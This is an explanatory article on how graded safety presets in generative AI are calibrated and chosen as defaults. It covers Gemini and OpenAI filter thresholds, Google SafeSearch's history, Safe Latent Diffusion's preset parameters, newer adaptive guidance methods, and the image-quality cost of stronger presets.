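# Graded safety presets in generative AI: how the levels are calibrated and which one becomes the default

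## What a graded safety preset is

A graded safety preset is one of a few named or numbered levels that set how strongly a safeguard acts in a generative AI system. One safety method for the image generator Stable Diffusion has the levels weak, medium, strong and max, while Google's Gemini models have off, block few, block some and block most. A developer or user can pick a level, and a default applies if nobody does. Most of these presets control one of two mechanisms. Safety guidance changes the generation process to steer the output away from unwanted content. A filter scores the prompt or the output and blocks it if the score is too high, without changing the generation process.

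*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds safety guidance with four presets to Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns text into pictures. Suppose a user asks for an oil painting of a nude. The weak preset may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in an oil painting, so the user probably gets the nude. At medium, the figure tends to wear something like a bikini, and at strong, something closer to a dress. The user gets a picture at all three levels. The paper offers different levels because users' needs differ. For example, a nude that suits a professional artist is a problem if the user is a four-year-old.

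With a filter, by contrast, the chosen level determines only whether a reply gets through and doesn't change its wording. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a documentation page for Gemini on Google Cloud (copy of July 2026), includes a sample prompt that asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, with a standing instruction to be as mean as possible. In the sample output, the filter gave the reply a harassment score of 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Google counts as medium. A second score, for how bad the harm would be, was also medium. The sample ran at the strictest level, and the developer's program received no text, only a code giving safety as the reason. By Google's stated rules, the middle level would also have blocked the reply, while the most lenient blocking level, which stops only content that scores high, would have let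 all five insults through.

### Steering and blocking

So guidance changes the reply itself, whereas a filter either blocks the reply or lets it through. Google describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior. When a filter blocks a reply, it empties the text field and sends nothing back to the model.

A blocked request is usually easy to notice. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API (copy of October 2026), the request fails with an error and a code identifying the cause, so the developer can reword the request or change the level. Guidance produces no error, so someone who asked for a nude and got a bikini may conclude that the model draws badly. Schramowski and colleagues saw this problem and worried that others could use similar techniques to censor models. They urged anyone who deploys their method to state openly what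 content it suppresses.

Guidance is easier to understand with some knowledge of how Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, makes a picture. In training, its developers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to recover the originals. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, like the static on an old television. The network estimates the noise in the image, the system subtracts a little of that estimate, and the network estimates again from what remains. Removing all the noise at once would be far too hard, so the system repeats this small step, typically around 50 times, until a clean picture is left.

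At every step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference, which pulls the picture toward the prompt. Safety guidance adds a third estimate, for a text that lists unwanted things such as violence, nudity and drug use, and pushes the picture away from that text. A strong push from the first steps can change the whole composition because the main parts of the picture do not exist yet, while a push that begins later mostly changes details. Schramowski and colleagues saw clothing appear earlier in the process with stronger presets.

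Guidance therefore needs access to the generation process itself, whereas a filter needs only the prompt or the finished output, so a filter is much easier for an outsider to add. The two can also be used together. Stable Diffusion came with its own filter, a "safety checker" that examines each finished image and withholds it if it looks inappropriate. For sensitive uses, such as those involving children, Schramowski and colleagues recommended using such a check along with their strongest guidance.

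### Scores, misses and wrong blocks

A filter uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. The classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the filter starts to block. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

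The score is an estimate, so the filter will sometimes block harmless content (a wrong block, or false positive) and sometimes let harmful content through (a miss, or false negative). Raising the threshold makes the filter block less, which generally means fewer wrong blocks and more misses. Lowering it does the opposite, so a stricter filter has a lower threshold. The midpoint, 0.5, is not automatically the best threshold, and Google warns against it when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the content to catch is rare.

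Guidance can also miss content it should remove. For example, the oil painting stays nude at the weak level, which is a miss if the user is a child. Guidance may also change a harmless picture, but this is a milder failure than wrongly blocking it because the user still gets an image.

Suppose a filter gives a reply a score of 0.6, and the vendor offers strict, medium and lenient levels with thresholds at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The strict and medium levels block the reply, and the lenient one passes it. A filter preset is just a name for one point on a continuous scale. Replies scoring 0.51 and 0.79 would be treated the same at every level, although the classifier rates them differently. If the vendor moved the medium threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, the reply scoring 0.6 would pass at medium, even though the level's name hadn't changed.

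Suppose also that the reply is harmless, perhaps a rude joke, and is one of a batch of ten. The other four harmless replies score 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The five harmful ones score 0.35, 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95.

| Level | Threshold | The reply that scores 0.6 | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | blocked | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | passes | 0 | 3 |

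No threshold classifies all ten replies correctly, because the harmless and harmful ones have overlapping scores. A better classifier would shrink the overlap, while choosing another preset only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

A level also doesn't determine what happens to a given request. Google gives a second sample output for the stubbed-toe prompt, again at the strictest level, in which the harassment score is about 0.0003 and nothing is blocked. The model probably wrote a milder list that time, since the filter scores the reply and replies vary from run to run.

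Guidance presets are points on a scale too, though each of them bundles several numbers instead of one.

### Who sets the level

Up to five parties have a hand in the level, and each chooses within what the earlier ones left open.

The model maker decides which safeguards come with the model. Google, for instance, ties its adjustable filters to model versions and, as of July 2026, does not update the filter of a version it has already released. Makers who release a model openly give up most of this control. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image generator on lexica.art requests that they knew Stable Diffusion's safety checker would block, and it produced the images, apparently without restriction.

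The next party is the API provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers and lets other software send it requests. Google is both the maker and the provider of Gemini. The provider runs the filters and decides which parts of them customers can adjust. As of October 2026, Google blocks content that endangers children regardless of the level chosen, and no customer can change that. As of July 2026, Google Cloud has a setting that removes the blocking but still returns the scores, though it is not available to every customer.

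Many people use a model through a tool built on its API, and the tool's builders often choose the safety settings for them. Home Assistant's *Google Gemini*, the November 2026 guide to using Gemini in that home-automation software, says users must turn off "recommended settings", which picks the model and its settings for them, before they can set the safety thresholds. Msty's *Set Safety Settings When Using Gemini Models* says the app has no settings screen for Gemini's safety levels. A tool can also add a threshold where the provider left the choice open. Mozilla.ai's *openai moderation guardrail* takes the scores from OpenAI's moderation service and rejects anything that OpenAI flags or that scores above 0.5, a threshold the developer can change.

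The application developer usually has the most direct control. Google's guide *Understand and configure safety settings* explains how developers set the thresholds in their app's code, while the classifiers that apply them stay on Google's servers. Developers can set each category of harm separately. In Google's example, a video game maker might allow more dangerous content in the dialogue than another developer would.

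The end user sees a control only if someone earlier in the chain built one. Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini, has a slider for each category. If an app's developer fixed the thresholds in code, the user may not know that levels exist.

### Why a short list, and where it came from

Vendors could let customers enter any number, and some do nearly that. OpenAI's *Moderation* (copy of August 2026) describes a service that returns a flag and, for each category, a raw score between 0 and 1, from which developers can build their own rules. According to the same document, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time." A named level spares the customer that work, because the vendor can adjust the number behind the name. Named levels are also easier to use, because few people know whether they want 0.4 or 0.55,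 but most can say whether they want a lot of blocking or a little. Testing is probably another reason to offer only a few levels. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each of 4,703 prompts to test their presets, or about 47,000 images per preset, which is feasible for four settings but not for every possible combination of numbers. However, a customer whose ideal setting lies between two levels has to choose one of them.

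Web search had graded filters long before generative AI did. Google introduced SafeSearch in 2000 to remove pornography from search results, and by 2003 it had three levels: no filtering, a moderate level meant to remove only explicit images, and full filtering. Moderate was the default. In *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*, Edelman tested the full level in April 2003 with about 2,500 search terms and listed 15,796 web addresses that it left out. Most seemed unrelated to sex, including the US Congress's index of legislation, the Israeli prime minister's office and a page titled "Hardcore Visual Basic Programming". The search terms were chosen ad hoc, and roughly a quarter of the addresses were missing from Google's stored copies of the web, which may be why they were left out, regardless of their content. Even so, the filter wrongly blocked a great many pages, and searchers could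 not see which ones because the next result moved up to fill the gap. Edelman also noted that a given system usually cannot reduce its wrong blocks without letting more unwanted material through, a trade-off that still applies to today's filters.

Search Engine Watch's *Harvard Criticizes Google’s Adult Content Filter* replied that the filter could still be useful, because an unfiltered search for "dolls for girls" put a site of erotic and fetish photographs among the top results, and strict filtering removed it. A parent or teacher may reasonably accept losing a few government pages to keep such sites out.

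SafeSearch still has three levels, which Google calls Filter, Blur and Off as of August 2026. Blur is the default for most people. It obscures explicit images but can still show explicit text and links. Filter is the default where Google's systems indicate that the user may be under 18. Parents, schools and network administrators can lock the setting, so as many parties can be involved in choosing a level as with Gemini.

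A screenshot in the Berkman Center's *Google SafeSearch 'Moderate' Setting Fails to Filter 'Playboy'* shows that in 2003 a search for "playboy" returned the same top ten results at the moderate level as with no filtering. Moderate was the default, so people who had never changed the setting got no protection for that search, although the level's name implied some. The same questions now apply to generative AI. How do vendors choose the numbers behind the names, and how many more altered pictures or wrong blocks does each step up cause? Which level does a product ship with, and does that change what developers and users go on to do? Can anyone tell from a word like "moderate" how much risk is left?

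## How guidance presets are built: Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion defines each of its levels (weak, medium, strong and max) by five numbers. These control a safety term that the method adds to classifier-free guidance, the formula Stable Diffusion uses to follow a prompt. Schramowski and colleagues published the numbers, so anyone can work out what each level does.

### Three noise predictions

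Before classifier-free guidance, developers steered diffusion models with a separate classifier that judged the unfinished picture at every step. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so developers had to train special ones, as Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024). Classifier-free guidance avoids this. During training, developers hide the captions of a random share of the pictures, so the network learns to predict noise both with a text and without one. To generate a picture, the system combines the two predictions:

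guided prediction = u + s_g × (p − u)

Here u is the prediction without any text, p is the prediction with the user's prompt, and s_g is the guidance scale, usually no higher than 20. At a scale of 1, the result is p. At 7.5, a common setting, the result is 7.5 times as far from u as p is, in the same direction. The pictures then match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numbers called latent elements, and applies the formula to each number separately.

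Safe Latent Diffusion's third prediction, h, is for a list of 20 harmful concepts, including hate, suicide, nudity, blood, theft and weapons. The list follows the content policies of image generators such as DALL-E. All four presets use the same list, so a stronger preset pushes harder against the same concepts rather than forbidding more of them. Developers can change the list, and Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the manual for a widely used version of the method, shows how.

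With the safety term γ, the formula becomes:

guided prediction = u + s_g × (p − u − γ)

γ = μ × (h − u)

The difference h − u points toward the harmful concepts, so subtracting it moves the picture away from them. Each latent element has its own weight μ, which sets how much of the difference to subtract, from none (0) to all (1).

Suppose one element has u = 0.100, p = 0.110 and h = 0.105, and the guidance scale is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.100 + 7.5 × 0.010 = 0.175. With a safety weight of 1, γ is 0.005 and the result is 0.100 + 7.5 × (0.010 − 0.005) = 0.1375. The safety term halves the prompt's effect because the harmful text moves the element half as far in the same direction.

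The method needs no extra training and no classifier, because h comes from what the network already learned about nudity or violence. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, since a model trained without any would be harder to steer away from such content. They also warn that someone could reverse the direction of the push to build a model that generates mostly inappropriate images.

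### The five settings

Two of the settings, λ and s_S, determine the weight μ. Both work on d, the prompt prediction minus the harmful-concept prediction (p − h):

μ = min(1, s_S × |d|) if d is less than λ, and μ = 0 otherwise

λ determines which elements the safety term changes at all. Schramowski and colleagues call it a threshold, but it works the opposite way from a filter's threshold. Raising λ brings more elements under the safety term and so makes the preset stricter.

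The safety scale s_S determines how quickly the weight rises to 1 as d grows. An element that passes the λ test has full weight once the size of d reaches 1/s_S, which is 0.005 at Weak and 0.0002 at Max. Raising the scale has no effect on an element that already has full weight.

The published formula has max(1, |φ|), where φ is s_S × d, instead of the min used above. This is almost certainly a slip. Using max would make 1 the smallest possible weight instead of the largest, and at the Max preset an element with a d of −0.4 would get a weight of 2,000. But the accompanying text describes clipping the weight to avoid damaging the image, and explains that a larger scale merely sets more values to 1, which is true only with min. Koulischer and colleagues also write min when they restate the formula, as do Yu and Moon (2025) in *SP-Guard*, a later guidance method.

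The warm-up δ is the number of steps before the safety term starts to act. In a 50-step run with a warm-up of 15, the safety term acts during the last 35 steps and mostly changes details.

The last two settings, s_m and β_m, control momentum, which strengthens a correction that keeps pointing the same way:

γ = μ × (h − u) + s_m × ν

next ν = β_m × ν + (1 − β_m) × γ

ν is a running average of past corrections and starts at zero. A higher β_m makes it change more slowly, and s_m sets how much of it the system adds to the current correction. If μ × (h − u) stayed the same from step to step, momentum would gradually raise the correction to about 1.4 times that amount at Medium and to twice that amount at Strong and Max. The average also builds up during the warm-up, before any correction takes effect. At Strong, the first correction would therefore already be about 1.7 times its size without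 momentum. This helps with unwanted content that fills much of the picture, such as a large nude figure that took shape during the warm-up. Momentum can also keep a correction going for a few steps after an element stops passing the λ test.

These are the published values. "Hyp" is short for hyperparameters, settings that people choose by hand.

| Preset | Warm-up δ | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | Momentum memory β_m |
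|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyp-Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Hyp-Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hyp-Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hyp-Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The steps between levels are very uneven. λ rises by 0.01 from Weak to Medium and by 0.015 from Medium to Strong, and then becomes 40 times as large at Max. The effect is easiest to see in the weight that a single latent element receives, leaving out warm-up and momentum:

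| d (prompt minus harmful prediction) | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.002 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, Weak gives 200 × 0.002 = 0.4, while the other presets reach the limit of 1. In the next two rows, each step up in λ adds a narrow band of elements. In the last row, the prompt and the harmful list produce quite different predictions, and only Max applies guidance. With λ at 1.0, hardly any element is exempt, so Max changes nearly the whole picture, while Strong changes parts of it. A developer who finds Strong too weak and Max too destructive has to choose settings by hand from the wide range between them.

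The test also has no negative counterpart to λ, so an element with a d of −0.4 gets full weight at every level, even Weak. It is therefore only roughly true that the safety term acts where the prompt's prediction is close to the harmful one.

### How the authors chose the values

Schramowski and colleagues recommend a range for each setting. They call λ the most important parameter and advise keeping it between 0 and 0.03, because the method relies on what the model itself has learned about inappropriate content. They suggest a safety scale of 100 to 3,000. The warm-up should last 5 to 20 steps, so that the composition can form before guidance starts. It should never take up more than half the run. The momentum scale should stay at or below 0.5, with β_m between 0.3 and 0.7.

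Max breaks three of these recommendations by having no warm-up, a safety scale of 5,000, and a λ more than 30 times the recommended limit. "Safe Latent Diffusion" acknowledges that Max probably conflicts with the aim of changing the picture as little as possible.

Schramowski and colleagues illustrate the levels with example pictures. Weak usually removes superficial splatters of blood, but severe injuries need a stronger preset. The bikini at medium and the dress at strong are examples of the same kind. The researchers also measured how often each preset still produced inappropriate images, but they don't report choosing the values to reach a target, such as at most 5% unsafe images. They believe the values offer "a decent trade-off", note that others can easily adapt them, and leave the choice of level to "the use case and individual preferences".

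This is reasonable for a research method, but it means that the names only indicate the presets' relative strength. Strong changes more than Medium, and the authors didn't choose the numbers for either preset to match a particular amount of remaining risk. All five settings change between Weak and Medium, and most change again at each later step, so comparing the presets also doesn't show which setting has the largest effect.

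### Why not just use a negative prompt?

Many image generators already have a simpler tool for keeping things out of a picture, called the negative prompt. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache", which almost guarantees a mustache because the text model handles negation poorly. Users usually fix this by typing "a mustache" into a second box, the negative prompt, and the system steers the image away from mustaches.

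A developer could put the list of harmful concepts in that box. In the version that Schramowski and colleagues tested, h then takes the place of u in the original formula:

guided prediction = h + s_g × (p − h)

Negative prompting is very close to Safe Latent Diffusion at full weight. When μ is 1 and momentum is zero, the safety formula simplifies to u + s_g × (p − h), which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its starting point. In the earlier example, the negative prompt gives 0.1425 and the safety term 0.1375. This explains the finding in Safe Latent Diffusion that Max often behaves much like a negative prompt.

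The lower presets have the advantage of leaving many elements alone, whereas a negative prompt acts on every element at every step. "Safe Latent Diffusion" reports that negative prompts always produced pictures very different from the originals and removed inappropriate content less reliably than the stronger presets. If the safety list occupies the negative prompt, users also can't use it to exclude other things, such as mustaches.

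Koulischer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that the strength of the push is constant. It should be strongest when the picture is close to the unwanted content and fade to nothing when it is far away. In simple models where they could calculate the exact answer, a negative prompt did the opposite. Their method estimates the probability at each step that the unwanted content is forming, then multiplies the push by the odds. At a probability of 1% the multiplier is about 0.01, at 50% it is 1, and at 90% it is 9. The system makes this estimate by checking whether the picture's latest state better matches the prediction that includes the unwanted content or the one that doesn't.

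They tested this on pictures of an English breakfast. When the unwanted content was eggs and sausage, both their method and an ordinary negative prompt removed the eggs. When it was a view of a skyline, their push dropped to zero and left the breakfast alone, while the negative prompt needlessly changed details such as a teacup. In a separate test on small pictures, where a model had to avoid producing one class of object, their method also did better than Safe Latent Diffusion when few forbidden pictures were allowed through. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is thin, because it covers only five prompts, each with its own hand-picked settings, and they did not use a classifier to check that the unwanted objects were gone.

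### Where a fixed preset falls short

Yu and Moon studied why Safe Latent Diffusion sometimes fails even at Max. One reason is that the weight μ is capped at 1. Once it reaches that cap, a very unsafe prompt gets no stronger push than a mildly unsafe one, apart from what momentum adds. They also show images that Max changed a great deal but that were still unsafe, in a different way.

Yu and Moon also mapped where the safety term acts. As the preset gets stronger, the affected area spreads from the nudity or blood to the background and other harmless parts. At Max it covers the entire picture, as the jump in λ would suggest. The weight formula doesn't concentrate the guidance on harmful content either. Among elements that pass the λ test, the weight grows with the distance between the prompt's prediction and the harmful one. At Weak, an element with a d of −0.002 gets a weight of 0.4, while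 one with a d of −0.0002, a much closer match to the harmful prediction, gets only 0.04. Yu and Moon argue that closer matches should get larger weights.

Their most important criticism for anyone choosing a level is that the right preset depends on the prompt. Medium was enough for one of their example prompts, but another needed Max. Even with Max on, their classifiers rated about 10% of images unsafe on the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected, and about 34% on a set designed to defeat safeguards. An operator who picks one preset for every user will therefore change some pictures more than necessary and leave others unsafe.

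The list of harmful concepts causes a further problem. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested Safe Latent Diffusion with different parts of the list, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. These are the shares of images that their classifiers rated harmful:

| Concepts in the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 67.2% | 52.8% |
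| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content only | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence only | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, a list containing only sexual terms eliminated nearly all the harmful images, while the full list left almost half of the images harmful. Steering away from hate alone gave slightly worse results than no guidance. Xiang and colleagues' explanation is that each category pushes the image in a different direction, so the pushes partly cancel out when one text covers them all.

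The size of the problem varies with the list and the model. Using every term in a more detailed 42-term list left 25.8% of the images for sexual prompts harmful, while using only the sexual terms left 2.8%. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 18.2% for the full list and 7.8% for the sexual terms alone. Adding more harms to the list can therefore weaken protection against each of them, whatever the preset is called.

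### Guidance that adapts to the prompt

Several newer methods replace part of the fixed preset with a measurement taken while the picture forms. Yu and Moon adapt the strength. Their method, SP-Guard, works as follows:

1. For the first 10 of 50 steps, the system computes the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture (p − u) and the direction of each harmful concept (h − u).
2. It measures how closely the prompt's direction matches each concept's direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
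3. It averages each concept's similarity over those steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's risk score. A negative score counts as zero.
4. From then on, it selects the tenth of the latent elements where the harmful concepts push hardest. The selected elements get a value between 1 and 2, and the rest get 0.
5. It multiplies this value by the risk score and by a strength of 4, which later falls to 1 to protect the details. The result takes the place of μ.

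Suppose an element has a value of 1.5. With a risk score of 0.1, its weight is 4 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6. With a risk score of 0.6, its weight is 3.6, far above the old limit of 1. A harmless prompt with a score near zero gets almost no correction. *Detect and Guide* (2025) also concentrates the correction on the unsafe region of the picture, which it finds using the model's attention maps. These maps show which parts of the picture a word relates to. The correction is stronger when the region is larger or the detection is more confident.

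Xiang and colleagues adapt the direction of the guidance but not its strength. They split the list into seven categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content. At every step, their system makes a separate harmful prediction for each category, picks the category whose direction best matches the prompt's, and runs Safe Latent Diffusion with that category only. All other settings stay the same, and their tests used the Max preset for these.

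Choosing the category again at every step seems to matter. When the language model GPT-4o sorted each prompt into a category only once, at the start, the share of harmful images fell from 25.2% to 12.3% on one set of prompts but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on another. With a new choice at each step, the share was 9.8% on both. This method is slower because seven categories need seven harmful predictions per step, so an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.

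*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an addition to existing safeguards that also chooses at each step whether to intervene further. The system first computes the safeguard's normal correction. It can then suppress, by adding a further push away from the harmful content. It can balance, by adding that push after removing some of the part that overlaps with the prompt's harmless content. Or it can release, by leaving the safeguard's correction unchanged.

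To choose, the system scores the two active options. An option qualifies only if it fits the harmless part of the prompt well enough, has limited overlap with it and affects a large enough area. The system takes the qualifying option that best matches the evidence of unsafe content. If neither qualifies, it releases. From step 36 of 50 onward, the extra push fades by up to 85%.

The method's developers tested it on 1,000 prompts written to produce nudity without explicit words. A classifier flagged 88.1% of the images from Safe Latent Diffusion alone and 16.9% when the method was added. Five PhD students, who did not know how each image had been made, judged 15.3% of the images from the combination unsafe.

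### What becomes of the levels

All of these methods still require someone to choose numbers. Yu and Moon set the strength of 4, the selected tenth and the 10 opening steps by hand. *Decoupled Safety Control* also uses fixed cut-offs for its scores, but it sets them once on separate calibration data and keeps them for every test, which is more systematic than the procedure behind the original presets.

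Presets could keep their named levels under all three methods, though the levels wouldn't always mean the same thing. With Xiang and colleagues' method, a developer could still choose Weak or Strong and would get a better-aimed push. With *Decoupled Safety Control*, the preset becomes a baseline that the system adds to when the evidence supports it. In SP-Guard, the natural setting for users to control is the strength, which is set to 4. Yu and Moon tried values from 2 to 6 in steps of 0.5, and a product could name three or four of them. Each level would then set how strongly the system reacts to a given amount of risk, so two users at the same level could get very different pushes depending on the risk.

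That would probably suit most users better, because they care about the finished picture, not how strongly guidance was applied. Someone who asks for a landscape could leave a strict level on with little downside. The risk score could also make guidance more visible by letting a product show users when and why the system intervened, a benefit that Yu and Moon mention.

The disadvantage is that protection now depends on the risk estimate, which can be wrong just as a filter's score can. If a harmful prompt is disguised well enough to look harmless in the first 10 steps, SP-Guard pushes only weakly. This may be why its results on adversarial prompts are mixed. It left fewer unsafe images than Max on one such set (25% against 34%), but more on the set that avoids explicit words (49% against 42%).

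## What stronger guidance costs in image quality

Each step from Weak to Max removes more inappropriate images but also moves the images further from what the model would otherwise have generated. Schramowski and colleagues measured both effects and concluded that greater safety did not reduce image quality. A later measurement on the same model showed a substantial loss of quality, more than half of it in the step to Max.

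### The original tests

To test the presets, Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. In September and October 2022 they searched for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying", "suicide" and "vandalism", on lexica.art, which hosts prompts that people have written for Stable Diffusion. They kept up to 250 prompts per search and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts in seven categories. They named the set I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". An automated check rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so blocking offensive words would do little to stop inappropriate images.

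The researchers generated ten images per prompt and ran two classifiers on each. Q16 checks for many kinds of inappropriate content and was trained on pictures that people in the US had rated from immoral to moral. NudeNet detects nudity, and the researchers counted only exposed genitals. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

The researchers measured image quality by generating pictures from harmless captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and computing the pictures' FID. A neural network reduces each picture to a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features with the same statistics for real photographs. A lower FID means the pictures, as a group, look more like photographs.

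| Preset | Flagged images | FID | Quality judged better or equal | Match to caption judged better or equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39% | 14.43 | – | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

The effect of guidance varies widely around the average. Max cut flagged images from 35% to 6% for sexual prompts, but only from 43% to 14% for violent ones. Some individual prompts also resist guidance much more than others. If someone tried 25 of the prompts, the worst one would produce an estimated 96% or so flagged images without guidance and still about 60% at Max.

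The last two columns come from a study with paid crowd workers, run because FID doesn't always match what people like. Workers saw pairs of images for the same prompt, one with guidance and one without. They judged which image had higher quality and which fitted the caption better, and could answer "I am indifferent" to either question. Each preset received about 6,000 judgements per question. Schramowski and colleagues interpreted the results as a slight preference for the guided images.

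This conclusion relies on counting ties in favour of guidance. If workers had clicked at random among the three answers, 66.7% of their judgements would have counted as "better or equal", and every preset scored below that. At Max, 36.4% of judgements favoured the unguided image, so the guided image won more often than it lost only if fewer than 27.2% of judgements were ties.

The breakdown of answers somewhat supports the researchers' case. They report that judgements shifted from indifference toward preferring the guided image as the presets got stronger, and suspect that guidance produced more cheerful pictures, such as happy pets. But at every level, 36 to 38% of judgements still favoured the unguided image on quality, and about 40% on matching the caption. The study may show that gains and losses roughly balance, but it doesn't rule out losses.

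### The price of each step

Yu and Moon remeasured all four presets in 2025 with the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same I2P prompts. They averaged the unsafe rate over four classifiers and also computed LPIPS, which compares each image with the one the model generates without guidance.

| Preset | Unsafe images | FID | LPIPS | FID points per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
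| No guidance | 25.16% | 19.36 | – | – |
| Weak | 19.45% | 20.65 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Medium | 15.27% | 22.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Strong | 11.56% | 25.83 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Max | 9.97% | 33.85 | 0.56 | 5.0 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much FID rises from the previous level for each percentage point by which unsafe images fall. From Strong to Max, for instance, FID rises by 8.02 points while unsafe images fall by 1.59 percentage points, a ratio of about 5.0. The ratio doubles at Medium and again at Strong, then rises more than fivefold at Max, which fits the large jump in the settings between Strong and Max.

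The figures alone aren't enough to establish that Strong is the best preset. Nobody knows how many FID points an avoided unsafe image is worth, and the answer surely differs between products.

How much image quality is lost for each percentage-point drop in unsafe images also depends on the prompts. Yu and Moon also tested the presets on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards. Going from Strong to Max cut unsafe images on that set from 52.73% to 33.83%, so the same rise in FID comes to only 0.42 points per percentage point, though that is still about twice the figure for the previous step (0.22). Max is therefore much more useful to an operator who expects deliberate attacks than the I2P results suggest.

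In most products, by contrast, harmful requests are rare, and the loss of image quality affects every user. If one request in 100 resembles an I2P prompt, moving from Strong to Max would prevent one or two unsafe pictures in 10,000, while the 9,900 made from other requests would come from a model with a noticeably worse FID. On these figures Max is a poor default for general use, though it may still be right for a product that has to keep unsafe images as rare as possible.

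The LPIPS column needs more careful interpretation than the FID column because Yu and Moon computed it on the I2P prompts, where some change is intended. LPIPS rises whether the guidance puts clothes on a nude figure or needlessly repaints the wall behind it. The steady rise from 0.17 to 0.56 shows that stronger presets change the images more, but not how much of the change was unwanted.

Yu and Moon were also promoting their own rival method, SP-Guard, which adjusts the strength of guidance to each prompt. On I2P it left 11.23% of images unsafe, with an FID of 20.78 and an LPIPS of 0.39. That is slightly safer than Strong, at nearly the same FID as Weak. Compared with no guidance, SP-Guard raises FID by about 0.10 points for each percentage-point reduction in unsafe images, against 0.48 for Strong. The advantage is large enough to take seriously, but a comparison by a group that wasn't testing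 its own method would be more convincing.

### Why the two studies disagree

The same calculation on the original figures gives very different results. The four steps raise FID by about 0.14, 0.11, 0.23 and 0.12 points per percentage point, so Max appears to lose little image quality for the protection it adds.

On safety, the two studies differ mostly in how they count unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues count an image as inappropriate even if only Q16 flags it. Yu and Moon average the results of four classifiers, so the same image counts as a quarter of an unsafe image. One of the four is Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which Schramowski and colleagues had rejected because it wrongly flagged too many images. Even so, both studies found that Max removes most of the flagged images, 77% in the original study and 60% in the later one. Xiang and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion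 1.5 and counted an image if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, found that the share of flagged images fell from 42.2% to 12.7%, a 70% reduction.

The quality figures are harder to reconcile. Even without guidance, the same model has an FID of 14.43 in one study and 19.36 in the other, and *Decoupled Safety Control* gives 25.04. FID depends on the number of images, among other things. In that last paper, one and the same method has an FID of 32.68 on 10,000 images and 26.54 on 30,000. FIDs from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared directly, but it is reasonable to compare how much each preset raises FID above the unguided model in the same study:

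| Preset | Rise in FID, Schramowski and colleagues | Rise in FID, Yu and Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 7% |
| Medium | 17% | 16% |
| Strong | 27% | 33% |
| Max | 30% | 75% |

The studies report fairly similar results up to Strong but differ at Max. The reason is unclear, though they may have used different software or different samplers (the procedure that removes the noise step by step). The evidence is therefore stronger for the moderate loss of image quality at the first three presets than for the very large loss at Max, which only one study found.

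The results at Max may also reflect classifier error. Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 flags some unobjectionable images, and they estimate that it does so at about the rate reported for Max. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless images, a model that produced no inappropriate images would still score 9%. If they also catch every inappropriate image, the true share of inappropriate images would be about 33% without guidance, then 22%, 11%, 4% and 0% as guidance gets stronger.

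On that reading, the step from Strong to Max removes everything that Strong left, whereas on the raw figures it removes less than a third. The loss of image quality per percentage point hardly changes, because the fall is still about four points. But getting from 4% to zero could matter a great deal to someone running a service for children.

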